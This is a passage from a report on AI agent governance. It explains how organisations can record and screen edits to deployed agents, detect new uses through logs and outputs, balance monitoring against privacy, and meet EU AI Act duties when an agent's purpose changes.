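This objection is mistaken because a model can be capable of tasks that an organisation has not approved it for. The housing agent's model could always have scored tenants, but the association had not approved it for that. A bank and a hospital could run the same model for different approved purposes, and either organisation's use could drift while the other's stayed the same.

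Regulators make a similar distinction. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) accepts that federal agencies can't report every use of off-the-shelf products separately, but requires an individual report on any high-impact use. An agency could cover routine drafting with a general certification, but would have to report separately if it used the same product to help decide who receives a benefit. Colorado exempts general chat tools only if nobody has configured or intended them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using their output for such decisions.

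The reply is much weaker when an organisation gives every employee a general assistant and tells them to use it wherever it helps. The organisation has approved almost anything, so a new use doesn't depart from the approved purpose. An employee can also start a new use by typing a request, without changing any setting that the owner could compare with the baseline. If a manager asks the assistant to rank staff for redundancy, for example, the configuration stays the same.

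The owner of such an assistant can still list the decisions it must not inform and treat the warning zone as off limits without separate approval. That sets an outer boundary but won't reveal gradual drift within it, and a written ban does little if managers praise staff for finding new uses. It's more effective to give each regular use its own statement of purpose and a named owner, for example once a team relies on the assistant every week to summarise complaints against tenants. But someone first has to notice the regular use, and the team may see it as just another way of using the assistant.

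## Recording and screening each edit

Once an agent has an approved purpose and a saved baseline, its owner can judge every edit against them. The owner needs a record that someone unfamiliar with the agent could follow a year later, and a way to pick out the few edits that need human review.

### The change record

A useful change record has eight fields. The entries below describe the housing team's week-12 edit, which copied tenants' scores to the arrears team.

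| Field | Entry for the week-12 edit | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Scores now also go to the arrears team's inbox | Which edit introduced this behaviour? |
| Who | The team's senior clerk | Who can explain the edit? |
| When | Monday of week 12, 10:40 | Which tenants could it have affected? |
| Stated reason | The arrears team wants to contact tenants earlier | Does anyone still need this, or can we remove it? |
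| Comparison with the baseline | New since launch: flags, rent ledger, scores, second recipient | How far has the agent moved from what reviewers approved? |
| Judgment | Needs re-review, because scores could inform action on arrears | Did anyone consider the purpose, and what did they conclude? |
| Approver | Pending: a manager outside both teams | Who accepted the risk, and did they stand to gain from the edit? |
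| Version to restore | Week-9 version, with its model and tool versions | What can the team go back to? |

Software can record what changed, who changed it, when, and which version came before, but a person has to write the reason and the judgment. In this case, whoever wrote the judgment would have had to read the list of decisions the agent's output must not inform, and would probably have stopped the edit.

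The last working version may not have been approved. Restoring the week-9 agent would stop the emails to the arrears team but keep the scores, so the record should also include the baseline's location.

A record is weak evidence if the people it describes can rewrite it. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source system for governing agents that treats unreviewed edits made after approval as a separate threat. The system saves snapshots of an agent's configuration in a history that people can add to but not alter. It also keeps a log in which each entry has a code that depends on the entry before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of codes. Anyone with the secret key used to make the codes could still forge the log, so the agent's owner shouldn't hold it.

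### Comparing versions automatically

Software can detect many edits by comparing two structured descriptions of an agent. AgentRiskBOM, the inventory format that Dutta and Moharir published in June 2026, has fields for an agent's owner, purpose, tools, credentials, memory, autonomy, approval steps and logs. For prompts, it stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes, so an owner can detect an edit without disclosing the prompt.

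Dutta and Moharir tested the format by using it to describe 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They made up to three random changes to each description, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, raising the agent's autonomy, turning off a log or removing an approval step. Their comparison program found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

The researchers made those changes in the same fields that the program compares, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program works. If an owner gave an agent a new credential without changing the description, the program would find no difference. The test also measured only how many risky changes the program caught, not how many harmless edits it would flag.

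Dutta and Moharir also scored each agent out of 100 on how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident involving it. The score depends partly on what the agent logs, how long the logs last, whether they resist tampering and whether anyone controls changes to the prompt. Coding agents averaged 34.6, and retrieval agents, which look up documents to answer questions, averaged 21.0. An organisation may add better logs when it deploys one of these agents, but it shouldn't assume that the product includes them.

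A changed hash shows that someone edited the text, but not what the new text means. Correcting a spelling mistake in the housing agent's instructions would produce a new hash, and so would adding "rate how likely this tenant is to fall behind".

An unchanged record can also mislead. In an experiment described in *ProbeID* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools' responses drifted, but the recorded version of every server stayed the same. Quadri lists similar gaps in KYA, which doesn't detect changes in how a provider's model behaves, in a tool's environment or in the documents an agent searches.

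Owners will learn less from watching an agent's list of tools as tools become more general. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other systems. Between November 2024 and February 2026, general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code the agent writes, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. A reviewer could guess why the housing agent had gained a tool for reading the rent ledger. But if the agent already had a browser, it could open the ledger, a credit agency's website or a court's eviction form without any change to its list of tools.

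Stein warns that if this trend continues, tracking agents' tools will become "increasingly uninformative" about which sectors are adopting agents, and suggests monitoring Skills and AGENTS.md files instead. The owner of a single agent has the same reason to read its instructions. The figures mostly reflect software developers, whose tools accounted for about 90% of downloads, so the mix may differ in office agents.

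### Checking whether an edit changes the purpose

The simplest way to find out what an edit means is to ask the person making it. A short questionnaire should ask for facts and leave the verdict to someone else:

- Will the agent do a task that isn't in the approved purpose?
- Will it affect people it didn't affect before?
- Will anyone new receive its output?
- Will it rank, flag, recommend action on or summarise particular people?
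- Will anyone check its output less than before?
- What could someone decide with the output that they couldn't decide before?

At two minutes each, 800 edits would take about 27 hours of editors' time a week.

Nobody appears to have measured how accurately people answer such questions about edits to agents. In a related study, *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large industrial company used an online questionnaire to classify their own AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Researchers watched 11 of them and found that some questions led people to think about how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for, which often produced the wrong classification. People answered more confidently when their system had a clearly defined purpose.

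Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Only 9% opened an expert's contact details, although users rated the availability of an expert very highly. An organisation therefore shouldn't rely on unsure editors to ask for help. Schnitzer and colleagues didn't compare the answers with experts' classifications, so their study gives no error rate.

A language model can instead compare the new instructions with the approved purpose and list any conflicts. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this. It checked the 500 most-downloaded Skills in a public registry for any that did something other than what they declared. A model that was simply asked to find inconsistencies caught 66% of the inconsistent Skills, and its other results imply that it wrongly flagged about 27% of the consistent ones. When the model listed what each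 Skill declared and what it did, and software matched the two lists, the method caught 87% and wrongly flagged about 15%.

The plain model was much worse at locating the problem. Only 12% of the specific inconsistencies it reported were valid, compared with 66% for the structured method. A reviewer should therefore treat a model's flag as a reason to look, but not rely on its explanation. The choice of model also matters, since the structured method caught only 57% of the inconsistent Skills when Meng and colleagues ran it with a lighter version of the same model.

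A real mismatch may still be harmless. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 80% of 49,943 Skills departed from their declarations in at least one way. Of the departures the researchers' system classified by cause, 81% were documentation gaps with no sign of an attack. If an approved purpose were written in a hurry, screening against it would produce many such alarms.

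Models can also overstate risk. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a fairly small model sorted invented AI systems by risk level under the AI Act. It recognised 88% of the high-risk systems but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones. Overstating risk is the safer mistake for a screen, but people have to spend time clearing the false alarms.

Asking for more than one judgment can help. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) describes a system in which a model judges twice whether a tool's description matches its code, and a further step settles any conflict. This made the system more accurate. An owner could similarly compare the editor's answers with the model's and send disagreements to a human reviewer.

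A human reviewer can phone the arrears team and ask what it plans to do with the scores, which comparing texts will not reveal. But reviewers can disagree. In Meng and colleagues' study, two experienced people labelled the Skills and disagreed about roughly one in eight. Their agreement scored 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 14 experts decided what kind of work each of Stein's tools supported, their agreement was only 0.32 on a similar scale. The tasks differed in several ways, but these results suggest asking reviewers whether an edit conflicts with a particular line of the approved purpose, instead of whether it is "significant".

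The way an edit is displayed also affects how hard it is to review. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants said seeing the formula behind an agent's changes made checking manageable instead of exhausting. For the housing agent, the reviewer could see "now rates tenants, using the rent ledger" above the 40 altered lines. *Arbiter* (2026) describes software that labels each part of a prompt by its role, such as safety or tool use, and lists the changes between versions without counting reformatting as rewriting.

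The reviewer should also see how the old and new versions answer the same past emails. *AgentDiff* (2026) reports that agents' behaviour diverges more when a request's meaning is changed than when its presentation is, at least for capable agents on manageable tasks. If an edit described as tidying the wording changes many of the answers, someone should find out why.

### The review load

Suppose an organisation's agents receive 800 edits a week and 1% of those edits change an agent's purpose. The 1% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the true share. Suppose also that the screen flags 90% of the purpose-changing edits (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

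- Of the 8 purpose-changing edits, it flags 8 × 0.90 = 7.2 and misses 0.8.
- Of the 792 harmless edits, it flags 792 × 0.05 = 39.6.

The reviewer receives about 47 flagged edits a week and spends about 12 hours checking them, at 15 minutes each. About 7 of the 47 change a purpose. The screen still misses about 42 purpose-changing edits a year.

The screens whose performance has been measured would create more work. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), the scanner with the highest detection rate caught 95.1% of malicious Skills but also blocked 17.8% of harmless ones. The table shows the weekly load, assuming each screen performs as well on purpose-changing edits as it did on the problem it was built for. No one has tested that assumption.

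| Screen | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged a week | Rightly flagged | Missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed screen | 90% | 95% | 47 | 7 | 42 |
| Meng and colleagues: plain model | 66% | 73% | 219 | 5 | 143 |
| Meng and colleagues: structured method | 87% | 85% | 122 | 7 | 55 |
| *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*: scanner | 95% | 82% | 149 | 8 | 20 |

With the plain model, the reviewer would need about 55 hours a week to check the flagged edits and would find nothing wrong with 98% of them. The reviewer may then start approving everything, so a screen with many false alarms can miss more bad edits than you would expect from its sensitivity.

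Spot checks are a poor way to find what a screen misses. With the assumed screen, only about one in 940 unflagged edits would change a purpose, so a reviewer could check a hundred every week and go two months without finding one. It's quicker to put invented purpose-changing edits through the screen and count how many it catches. If it catches 45 out of 50, its true sensitivity for edits like those is probably between 78% and 97%.

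### Hard triggers

Some edits should lead to a re-review whatever the screen's result. An owner could start with the hard triggers below, though nobody has tested this list. Software can find these from the agent's settings:

- a new recipient of the output, including another agent
- a new source of data about individuals
- wider credentials, or a tool that can alter records, contact people outside the organisation or move money
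- a general-purpose tool, such as a browser
- the removal of an enforced approval step or a log

Others depend on someone, or a model, reading the text correctly:

- a new group of people affected
- output that starts to rank, flag, recommend action on or summarise particular people
- the deletion of a stated limit

Switching models isn't on the list because upgrades are frequent and many are harmless. Instead, the owner can run a fixed set of tests after each switch and seek re-review if the new model allows a use that the old one didn't.

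In the housing example, the settings would have set off a hard trigger in week 6, when the team connected the rent ledger, and in week 12, when the arrears team became a recipient. They would also have set one off in week 15 if the workflow enforced the clerk's check. Someone would have had to read the instructions to notice the flags in week 3 and the scores in week 9.

Suppose that settings reveal five of the eight purpose-changing edits each week, close to the proportion in the housing example, and that 12 harmless edits also set off a trigger. Those 17 edits go straight to a full re-review. The screen checks the other 783 and flags about 42. It misses 0.3 purpose-changing edits a week, so the number missed each year falls from 42 to about 16. But people have to look at 59 edits a week instead of 47, including the 17 full re-reviews. The owner can reduce this work by reviewing several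 edits to the same agent together.

A risk score is a poor substitute for these triggers. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two formulas, which ranked the agents in a similar order but gave them the same risk label only 46% of the time. An edit could therefore go unreviewed because of which formula the organisation chose, whereas a trigger such as a new recipient doesn't depend on a formula.

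### How edits escape review

Owners may classify their own edits as minor because they want the feature or because the edit looks small to them. US federal agencies judge which of their own AI uses are "high-impact", a label that brings extra safeguards. The government technology news outlet FedScoop reported that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose such uses, though some of this may reflect the different work they do.

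The form for recording each edit should have no box marked "minor". Instead, the editor should answer factual questions, software should check the settings, and someone outside the team should recheck the answers for a random 5% of edits. With 800 edits a week and ten minutes for each check, rechecking takes nearly seven hours a week. The sample will contain few edits that change the agent's purpose, but it will show which teams often answer wrongly.

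Owners can also split one change into several edits, deliberately or not. For example, one edit might score tenants, another save the scores to a spreadsheet and a third share the spreadsheet with the arrears team. They can also split it between agents, so that one scores tenants and another sends the results. Comparisons with the baseline catch this, provided they also cover any agents that exchange data with the edited one. These comparisons take longer to read and repeat differences that someone has already judged harmless. Running them weekly for each agent, with earlier judgments attached, would limit the extra work. How much accumulated change should force a re-review is a separate decision.

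Some edits never reach the change record. *RIVA* (2026) describes the same problem in cloud computing, where urgent fixes and automatic adjustments leave systems different from their written definitions. An owner can block edits that bypass the record and have software compare the live configuration with the last recorded version every night. For the comparison to work, the platform must let software read all the relevant settings, and someone must maintain the comparison software. *RIVA* notes that detecting such differences across a large cloud system requires extensive tooling. The owner also needs an emergency route, such as one that lets staff publish an urgent fix but reverses it after a day unless someone has recorded it.

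A nightly comparison can't cover an agent that nobody has registered. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the tax agency's inventory of AI uses left out several tools that officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases. Searching purchase records and asking each department what it uses would find some missing systems, but would take staff time.

Software can look for unapproved agents on employees' computers. In a controlled test reported in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a detector found all 12 unapproved agents and raised no false alarms on nine ordinary workloads. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 74%, and it can't detect agents whose AI service it doesn't recognise. The organisation would also have to monitor employees' computers, which many employees may reasonably resent.

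## Finding new uses that no edit announces

Screening edits can't reveal a new purpose that arises without an edit. Staff may start asking the agent for something new, or people may use its output for a different decision, as the arrears team did. The owner therefore has to look at what people ask the agent, what it does, and what happens to its output.

Much of the evidence of new uses is in the agent's logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research, describes these as records that the surrounding software makes while the agent runs, including decisions and tool use that the final output may not reveal. Logs seldom show what people do with the output, so the owner also has to ask them.

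### Sorting requests by purpose

An owner can have a language model read each logged request and label its purpose. AI companies already do this on a large scale. *Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's tool for this, and *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used it to match millions of conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, to tasks in a US database of occupations.

The tool is now called Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as "what task is the user working on?" Software tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups similar free-text answers. Claude then writes a short description of each group. Researchers see the descriptions and counts but not the conversations. The tool drops any group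 that contains too few conversations or users.

In 2026 three outside research teams ran studies with it, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that a Stanford team found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of the conversations it studied, although earlier research had suggested they mostly kept such work for themselves. The team counted any work that affects others or is hard to undo as consequential, a much wider category than decisions about credit or housing. Still, an owner shouldn't assume staff will bring an agent only trivial work. The studies left out business accounts, so they can't show whether any particular company's agent has drifted.

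The housing association could take its questions from the approved purpose:

- Which approved task does this request belong to, if any?
- Does it mention a decision that the output must not inform, such as eviction?
- Does it ask the agent to rank, flag, recommend action on or summarise a particular person?

Each question needs a "none" option, because Anthropic found that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. The wording also needs testing on the agent's own requests, because some of the outside teams' questions worked well on a public collection of mostly casual chats but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Nobody could read those conversations to check the categories, but an agent's owner can usually read a small sample of its requests.

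A request does not always show what it is for, however well the owner words the questions. "Summarise this tenant's emails since January" could come from a clerk preparing a reply or someone preparing an eviction.

### Watching the mix of tool calls

An owner can also count how often the agent uses each tool and compare the mix with that of the month after its last full review. *AgentLogs* (2026) reports this mix for coding agents on GitHub, based on 28.5 million tool calls. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls, shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) 37.4%, and setup and progress updates 14.2%.

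A simpler profile uses the three categories in Stein's study of public tools: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it and action tools change something outside the agent. Action tools' share of downloads, the study's proxy for use, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. An owner can count an agent's actual tool calls instead. If the housing agent started reading many more old emails without drafting more replies, someone might be using it to compile files on tenants.

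*Scope Creep Detection*, a proposed specification for agents that run on Microsoft's software, distinguishes hard signals from soft ones. An agent's first use of a tool or data source outside its baseline is a hard signal, which triggers an alert and, where possible, a block. Activity at three times the weekly median is a soft signal, which a person reviews before anyone imposes stricter controls. The specification includes tests for an organisation to run but reports no results.

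When an agent has general-purpose tools, the list of tools and the mix of calls both reveal less about what the agent is being used for, so the owner also needs logs of which files or web pages it opened. Even then, the log entries can be identical whether the agent read a tenant's emails to answer a question or to support an eviction.

Analysing calls one at a time makes new uses harder to find. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Anthropic could not connect separate calls into longer sequences or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. An agent's owner can usually do both, so it has a better chance of working out what the calls were for.

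### Why a rare use needs its own alarm

Requests and tool calls both give the owner a set of shares that change over time. A common way to test for change is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. For each category, the owner multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new and old shares, then adds up the results:

*PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)*

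By custom, a value below 0.1 means that nothing much has changed. Suppose requests about a consequential decision rise from 0.1% to 0.6% of the total:

- consequential requests: (0.006 − 0.001) × ln(0.006 ÷ 0.001) = 0.005 × 1.792 = 0.00896
- all other requests: (0.994 − 0.999) × ln(0.994 ÷ 0.999) = 0.00003

The index is about 0.009, less than a tenth of the alarm level. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent would be involved in 60 people's cases instead of 10, and the population would still count as stable under the test. The share would have to reach about 3%, or 300 requests a month, to set off the alarm.

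Harmless changes can trigger it much sooner. If a cold spell raises repairs from 50% to 66% of tenants' emails, while rent falls from 30% to 22% and complaints from 20% to 12%, the index is 0.11. It measures how far the whole mix has moved, so an email about a broken boiler counts as much as one about an eviction. It is still useful for noticing a broad shift, such as a steady increase in requests for legal advice.

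Sampling has a similar weakness. If a use makes up 0.1% of requests, the chance that a random sample of *n* requests misses it entirely is 0.999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example, the owner needs 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994*

That means about 3,000 requests, and a monthly check of 100 would miss the use nine times out of ten. Even 3,000 is enough only if whoever reads the requests recognises every instance of the use. A model that recognises only 80% of instances would need a sample of about 3,750. An agent that handles 500 emails a week would take six weeks to receive 3,000, so its owner should have software check every request instead of sampling.

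A rare but serious use, such as asking for help choosing whom to evict, should therefore lead to a check after one confirmed request, whatever its share of the total. False alarms are manageable if a person confirms each flag before anyone acts on it. If the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, 3,000 requests will produce about 30 false flags and three real ones, which someone could read in about half an hour.

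The published usage studies leave out rare uses. Anthropic notes that its analysis of tool calls will not show tasks performed by only a few customers, and it plans to raise the minimum group size in future studies with outside researchers. That protects privacy in research about millions of people, but an owner who copied the method would filter out the first eviction request along with other rare uses.

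### Replaying the log against the permitted process

A request that looks ordinary by itself may not fit the work around it. *Purpose Control* (Petković, Prandi and Zannone, 2011) presents a way to check this automatically. The method defines a purpose as the process an organisation follows to achieve it, then tests whether the logged actions could have come from that process.

Their example is set in an invented hospital. Bob, a cardiologist, may read a patient's record for treatment, but may use it to find candidates for a clinical trial only if the patient has agreed. He wants more candidates, so he tells the system that he is reading the records for treatment. Access controls let him open the records because cardiologists may read them for that purpose, but the controls can't detect how he uses them afterward.

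Each log entry gives the user, role, action, record, task, case number, time and whether the task succeeded. The algorithm reads the entries for one case in order and tracks every point in the process that the case could have reached. If an entry belongs to a task already under way, the case stays where it is. If it belongs to a possible next task, the case moves on. If neither is true, the algorithm reports an infringement.

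One patient, Jane, appears in two cases. In the first, a general practitioner reads her record, starts a diagnosis but abandons it, and refers her to Bob. Bob orders a scan, which a radiologist carries out, and makes the diagnosis. The general practitioner then prescribes treatment and discharges her. All 16 entries fit the treatment process. The second case has one entry, in which Bob reads Jane's record. This entry doesn't fit the process, because a treatment case has to start with the general practitioner.

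The same check would work on the housing agent as it was first approved. A tenant's email arrives, the agent sorts it and drafts a reply (reading the repairs handbook first if necessary), and a clerk sends or rejects the draft.

| Case | Log entry | What the process allows at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 | Tenant's email arrives | An email arrives | Fits |
| 214 | Agent sorts it under rent | The agent sorts it | Fits |
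| 214 | Agent drafts a reply | The agent reads the handbook or drafts | Fits |
| 214 | Clerk sends the reply | A clerk sends or rejects it | Fits |
| 214 | Arrears officer opens the email and the reply | Nothing, because the case is closed | Infringement |
| 215 | Clerk asks which tenants have mentioned losing a job | An email arrives | Infringement |

Neither infringement involves an edit or a forbidden tool. The arrears officer may have had a good reason to look, so if a replay fails, someone should ask the officer about it before assuming misuse.

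Petković and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly decides whether a log fits a process, provided every loop in the process contains a step that the log records. The proof does not cover whether the process describes how people really work. A phone call leaves no entry, and an emergency may give a doctor good reason to depart from the usual steps. Bob could also hide his search by reusing Jane's real case number, but only at a point when the treatment process allowed him to read her record.

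AI agents add a difficulty because they may complete the same task in different ways. The coding agents in *AgentLogs* made an average of 45.6 tool calls per session, and a process model that prescribed each call would raise constant alarms. Petković and colleagues avoid this by describing broad tasks and allowing any action within a task that is under way. This makes the process model easier to write but could let an improper action through, so they also recommend separate access controls. They report encouraging early experiments but give no detection rates.

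Replay also finds misuse only after it has happened. In *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015) judged that existing proposals defined purposes ambiguously, gave too little support for enforcing them while a system was running, or both. A nightly replay could still catch misuse early enough if an agent's output takes weeks to affect anyone.

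### Following the output

Log replay can't trace how an output is used once it leaves the systems that keep the logs. If a clerk pastes the housing agent's scores into a spreadsheet and emails it to the arrears team, the agent's log will show only that it produced the scores for the clerk.

The owner can start with a list of everyone who receives the output directly, taken from delivery records and folder permissions, then ask each of them who else gets it. A question such as "Do you use this appropriately?" will usually get a yes. More useful questions are about particular events:

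- What did you last do with it?
- Who did you pass it to?
- What would you do tomorrow if it stopped arriving?

Someone on the arrears team who answered "I wouldn't know which cases to start with" would have revealed the new purpose. Asking takes a few minutes per person, so an owner could do it every quarter and whenever a new team appears on the list. People may answer cautiously if they think they have broken a rule, so it helps to explain that the aim is to review the use and that the review may well approve it.

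The owner can also compare the output with later decisions. Suppose the association starts 20 eviction cases in three months and 18 of the tenants had a score of 5, although only 30% of tenants with serious arrears had that score. If the scores played no part, about six of the 20 would be expected to have it. The difference doesn't prove that the scores influenced the decisions, because tenants who scored 5 may owe more. Comparing tenants with similar debts would show whether the score itself made a difference. This check works even if nobody admits to using the scores, but only after some tenants have received notices.

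Complaints and appeals can reveal a use that everyone inside the organisation now regards as normal. They rarely mention the agent. For example, a tenant might ask only why the association is evicting her when her neighbour owes more. The owner should therefore sort complaints by the decision they concern and look in each file for the agent's output. Whoever hears an appeal could also record whether the original decision-maker had seen that output.

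A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing has changed. People may not know how to complain, may find it too much trouble, or may already have lost their homes.

### What NIST and FINRA say about monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to find out why organisations have trouble monitoring AI after launch. It published the findings in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Participants said they lacked trusted standards, and one remarked, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far a system could depart from those baselines before someone had to act.

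Several of the other difficulties would obstruct a search for new uses. Logs are often scattered across systems, which makes it hard to replay a case from start to finish. Usage records don't reliably show what people intended. Some employees who have an approved tool still ask AI services certain questions through personal accounts, which the organisation can't see. People tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer only when they are unhappy. Participants also had no settled view on whether to check at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both.

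Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, such as whether a system still works as intended and whether it is secure. None specifically covers changes of purpose, though the compliance category includes checking use against acceptable-use policies. One participant asked how actual uses shift from what people expected before launch. The report collects practitioners' concerns but does not measure how common each problem is or test any solutions.

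The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025. It was FINRA's first annual oversight report to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the section *GenAI*, FINRA warns that agents may act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". It suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and handling of data, where to involve a person, how to track agents' actions and decisions, and how to restrict what they do.

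For generative AI in general, FINRA also suggests monitoring prompts and outputs, which may include logging both, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs regularly. FINRA says firms "may wish to consider" whether agents call for anything new, but its existing rules still apply, including the requirement for a reasonably designed system of supervision.

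Good logs would help a firm find a new use, but FINRA describes their aim as confirming that the system performs as expected and behaves compliantly. A firm could follow all of FINRA's suggestions and still not notice that staff had started using accurate client summaries to decide whom to turn away. This kind of drift could easily arise, because FINRA reports that its member firms use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them.

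### When monitoring becomes surveillance

Searching for new uses means examining what staff typed and what members of the public wrote. A tenant who mentioned her illness in an email about a broken boiler did not expect an auditor to read about it. Staff who know that someone reviews their requests may stop asking the agent sensible questions, or move to the personal accounts that NIST's participants described. Heavy monitoring could therefore hide the uses that the owner hoped to find.

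Monitoring can also drift from its original purpose. Logs that an organisation keeps to check an agent's purpose also show how many emails each clerk answers and how long each reply takes, and a manager may want them for performance reviews. *The GDPR fundamental principles*, from the Swedish data protection authority (IMY), includes questions about reusing personal data that apply well here, such as what kind of processing people could reasonably expect and what consequences it could have for them. Clerks who agreed to a safety check are unlikely to expect it to affect their pay.

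One reply is that software can read the conversations and show people only totals. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that employees get no access to raw conversations. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could extract private details from invented medical chats in a local copy of such a system, despite several layers of protection. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its live service, and outside testers who examined its published data could not identify any users.

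Reporting only totals protects privacy much less in a small office. If four clerks use the housing agent and the weekly count shows one request about eviction, everyone may know who made it. Hiding counts below five would protect that clerk, but it would also hide the new use. An owner can't keep users completely anonymous and also have an alarm that fires on a single request, because someone has to open the request to check the alarm.

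An owner can still limit the intrusion by starting with lists of recipients, counts of tool calls and comparisons with later decisions, none of which require anyone to read a tenant's email. Software can then check the text for the few decisions on the forbidden list, and a reviewer can open only the requests it flags. This is easier to justify than reading everything, because the people a hidden use would harm, such as tenants facing eviction, have a strong interest in someone finding it.

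The monitoring also needs its own approved purpose. This should state who may read the logs and how long the organisation keeps them, and it should bar managers from using them to assess staff. A written ban may not stop a curious manager, just as the COMPAS warning did not stop a judge from citing the score. It is safer to give the logs to someone outside the clerks' line of management and to record each time that person opens one.

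## Legal duties that follow when an AI system's purpose changes

An owner who finds that an agent has acquired a new purpose, or plans to give it one, may have legal as well as internal duties. As of December 2026, the legal duties depend heavily on where the owner is. The EU's data protection law, Canada's directive for federal departments and California's rules on risk assessments already apply. Colorado's law is due to start on 1 January 2027, and the most relevant part of the EU's AI Act will not apply until December 2027.

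### How rewriting instructions can make an owner a provider

The AI Act places most of the duties for a high-risk system on its provider, usually the developer, and fewer on deployers, the organisations that use it. Under the current text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, making a "substantial modification" to one, or changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

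Suppose that in March 2028 a retailer uses a general office agent to manage its recruitment inbox. The vendor has not classified the agent as high-risk. Its instructions are to file each CV under the right job and tell the applicant when to expect a reply. A personnel officer then adds a sentence: "Put the five strongest CVs for each job at the top of the folder and say why." The tools, data and model stay the same.

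Filing CVs is clerical work, but evaluating job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The exception for narrow procedural tasks does not apply, because the agent now profiles people by judging their suitability. The retailer has therefore become the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, reaches the same conclusion about a similar tool, which sends CVs to a general-purpose system to get a ranked shortlist. The new purpose matters legally even if nothing technical has changed.

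The retailer should have fulfilled the provider's duties before the officer published that sentence. It needed a risk management process, technical documentation, arrangements for human oversight and a conformity assessment. This assessment is a documented check against the Act's requirements, which providers of recruitment systems carry out themselves. The retailer also had to register the system in an EU database.

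The vendor is no longer the provider of the retailer's version, but it normally has to help the retailer comply. Amendments made in July 2026 specify that this help can include supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The vendor doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A retailer that missed that clause would have to document the model without being able to inspect it.

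If the vendor's sales materials had promoted the agent for hiring, the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat the agent as high-risk from the start, with the vendor as provider. If the retailer had built the agent itself, it might already be the provider and would then have a provider's duties without Article 25.

It is harder to say when everyday use amounts to a change of purpose. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general AI assistant. The personnel team still ranks applicants by hand, but some members use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and experience. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. Systematically comparing candidates seems more likely to count as a change of purpose than summarising one CV, but the Act doesn't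 settle either case.

Article 25 fits even less well when an agent takes on high-risk work by itself while pursuing a broader goal, because the article assumes that somebody modified the purpose and nobody did.

### Changing a system that is already high-risk

A system that has already been through a conformity assessment needs a new one if it undergoes a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which it was assessed. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider.

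Schnurr's main example is a system that a retailer bought to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to assess existing employees for promotion, gives it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. Together, these changes are likely to count as a substantial modification. Smaller ones are harder to classify:

- using the system for every job the company advertises
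- retraining it on the past year's applications, which may shift its accuracy for some groups
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off through the vendor's own settings
- receiving a new underlying model from the vendor

The change to the weights most resembles an ordinary edit of an agent. It can alter who gets an interview without new code or data.

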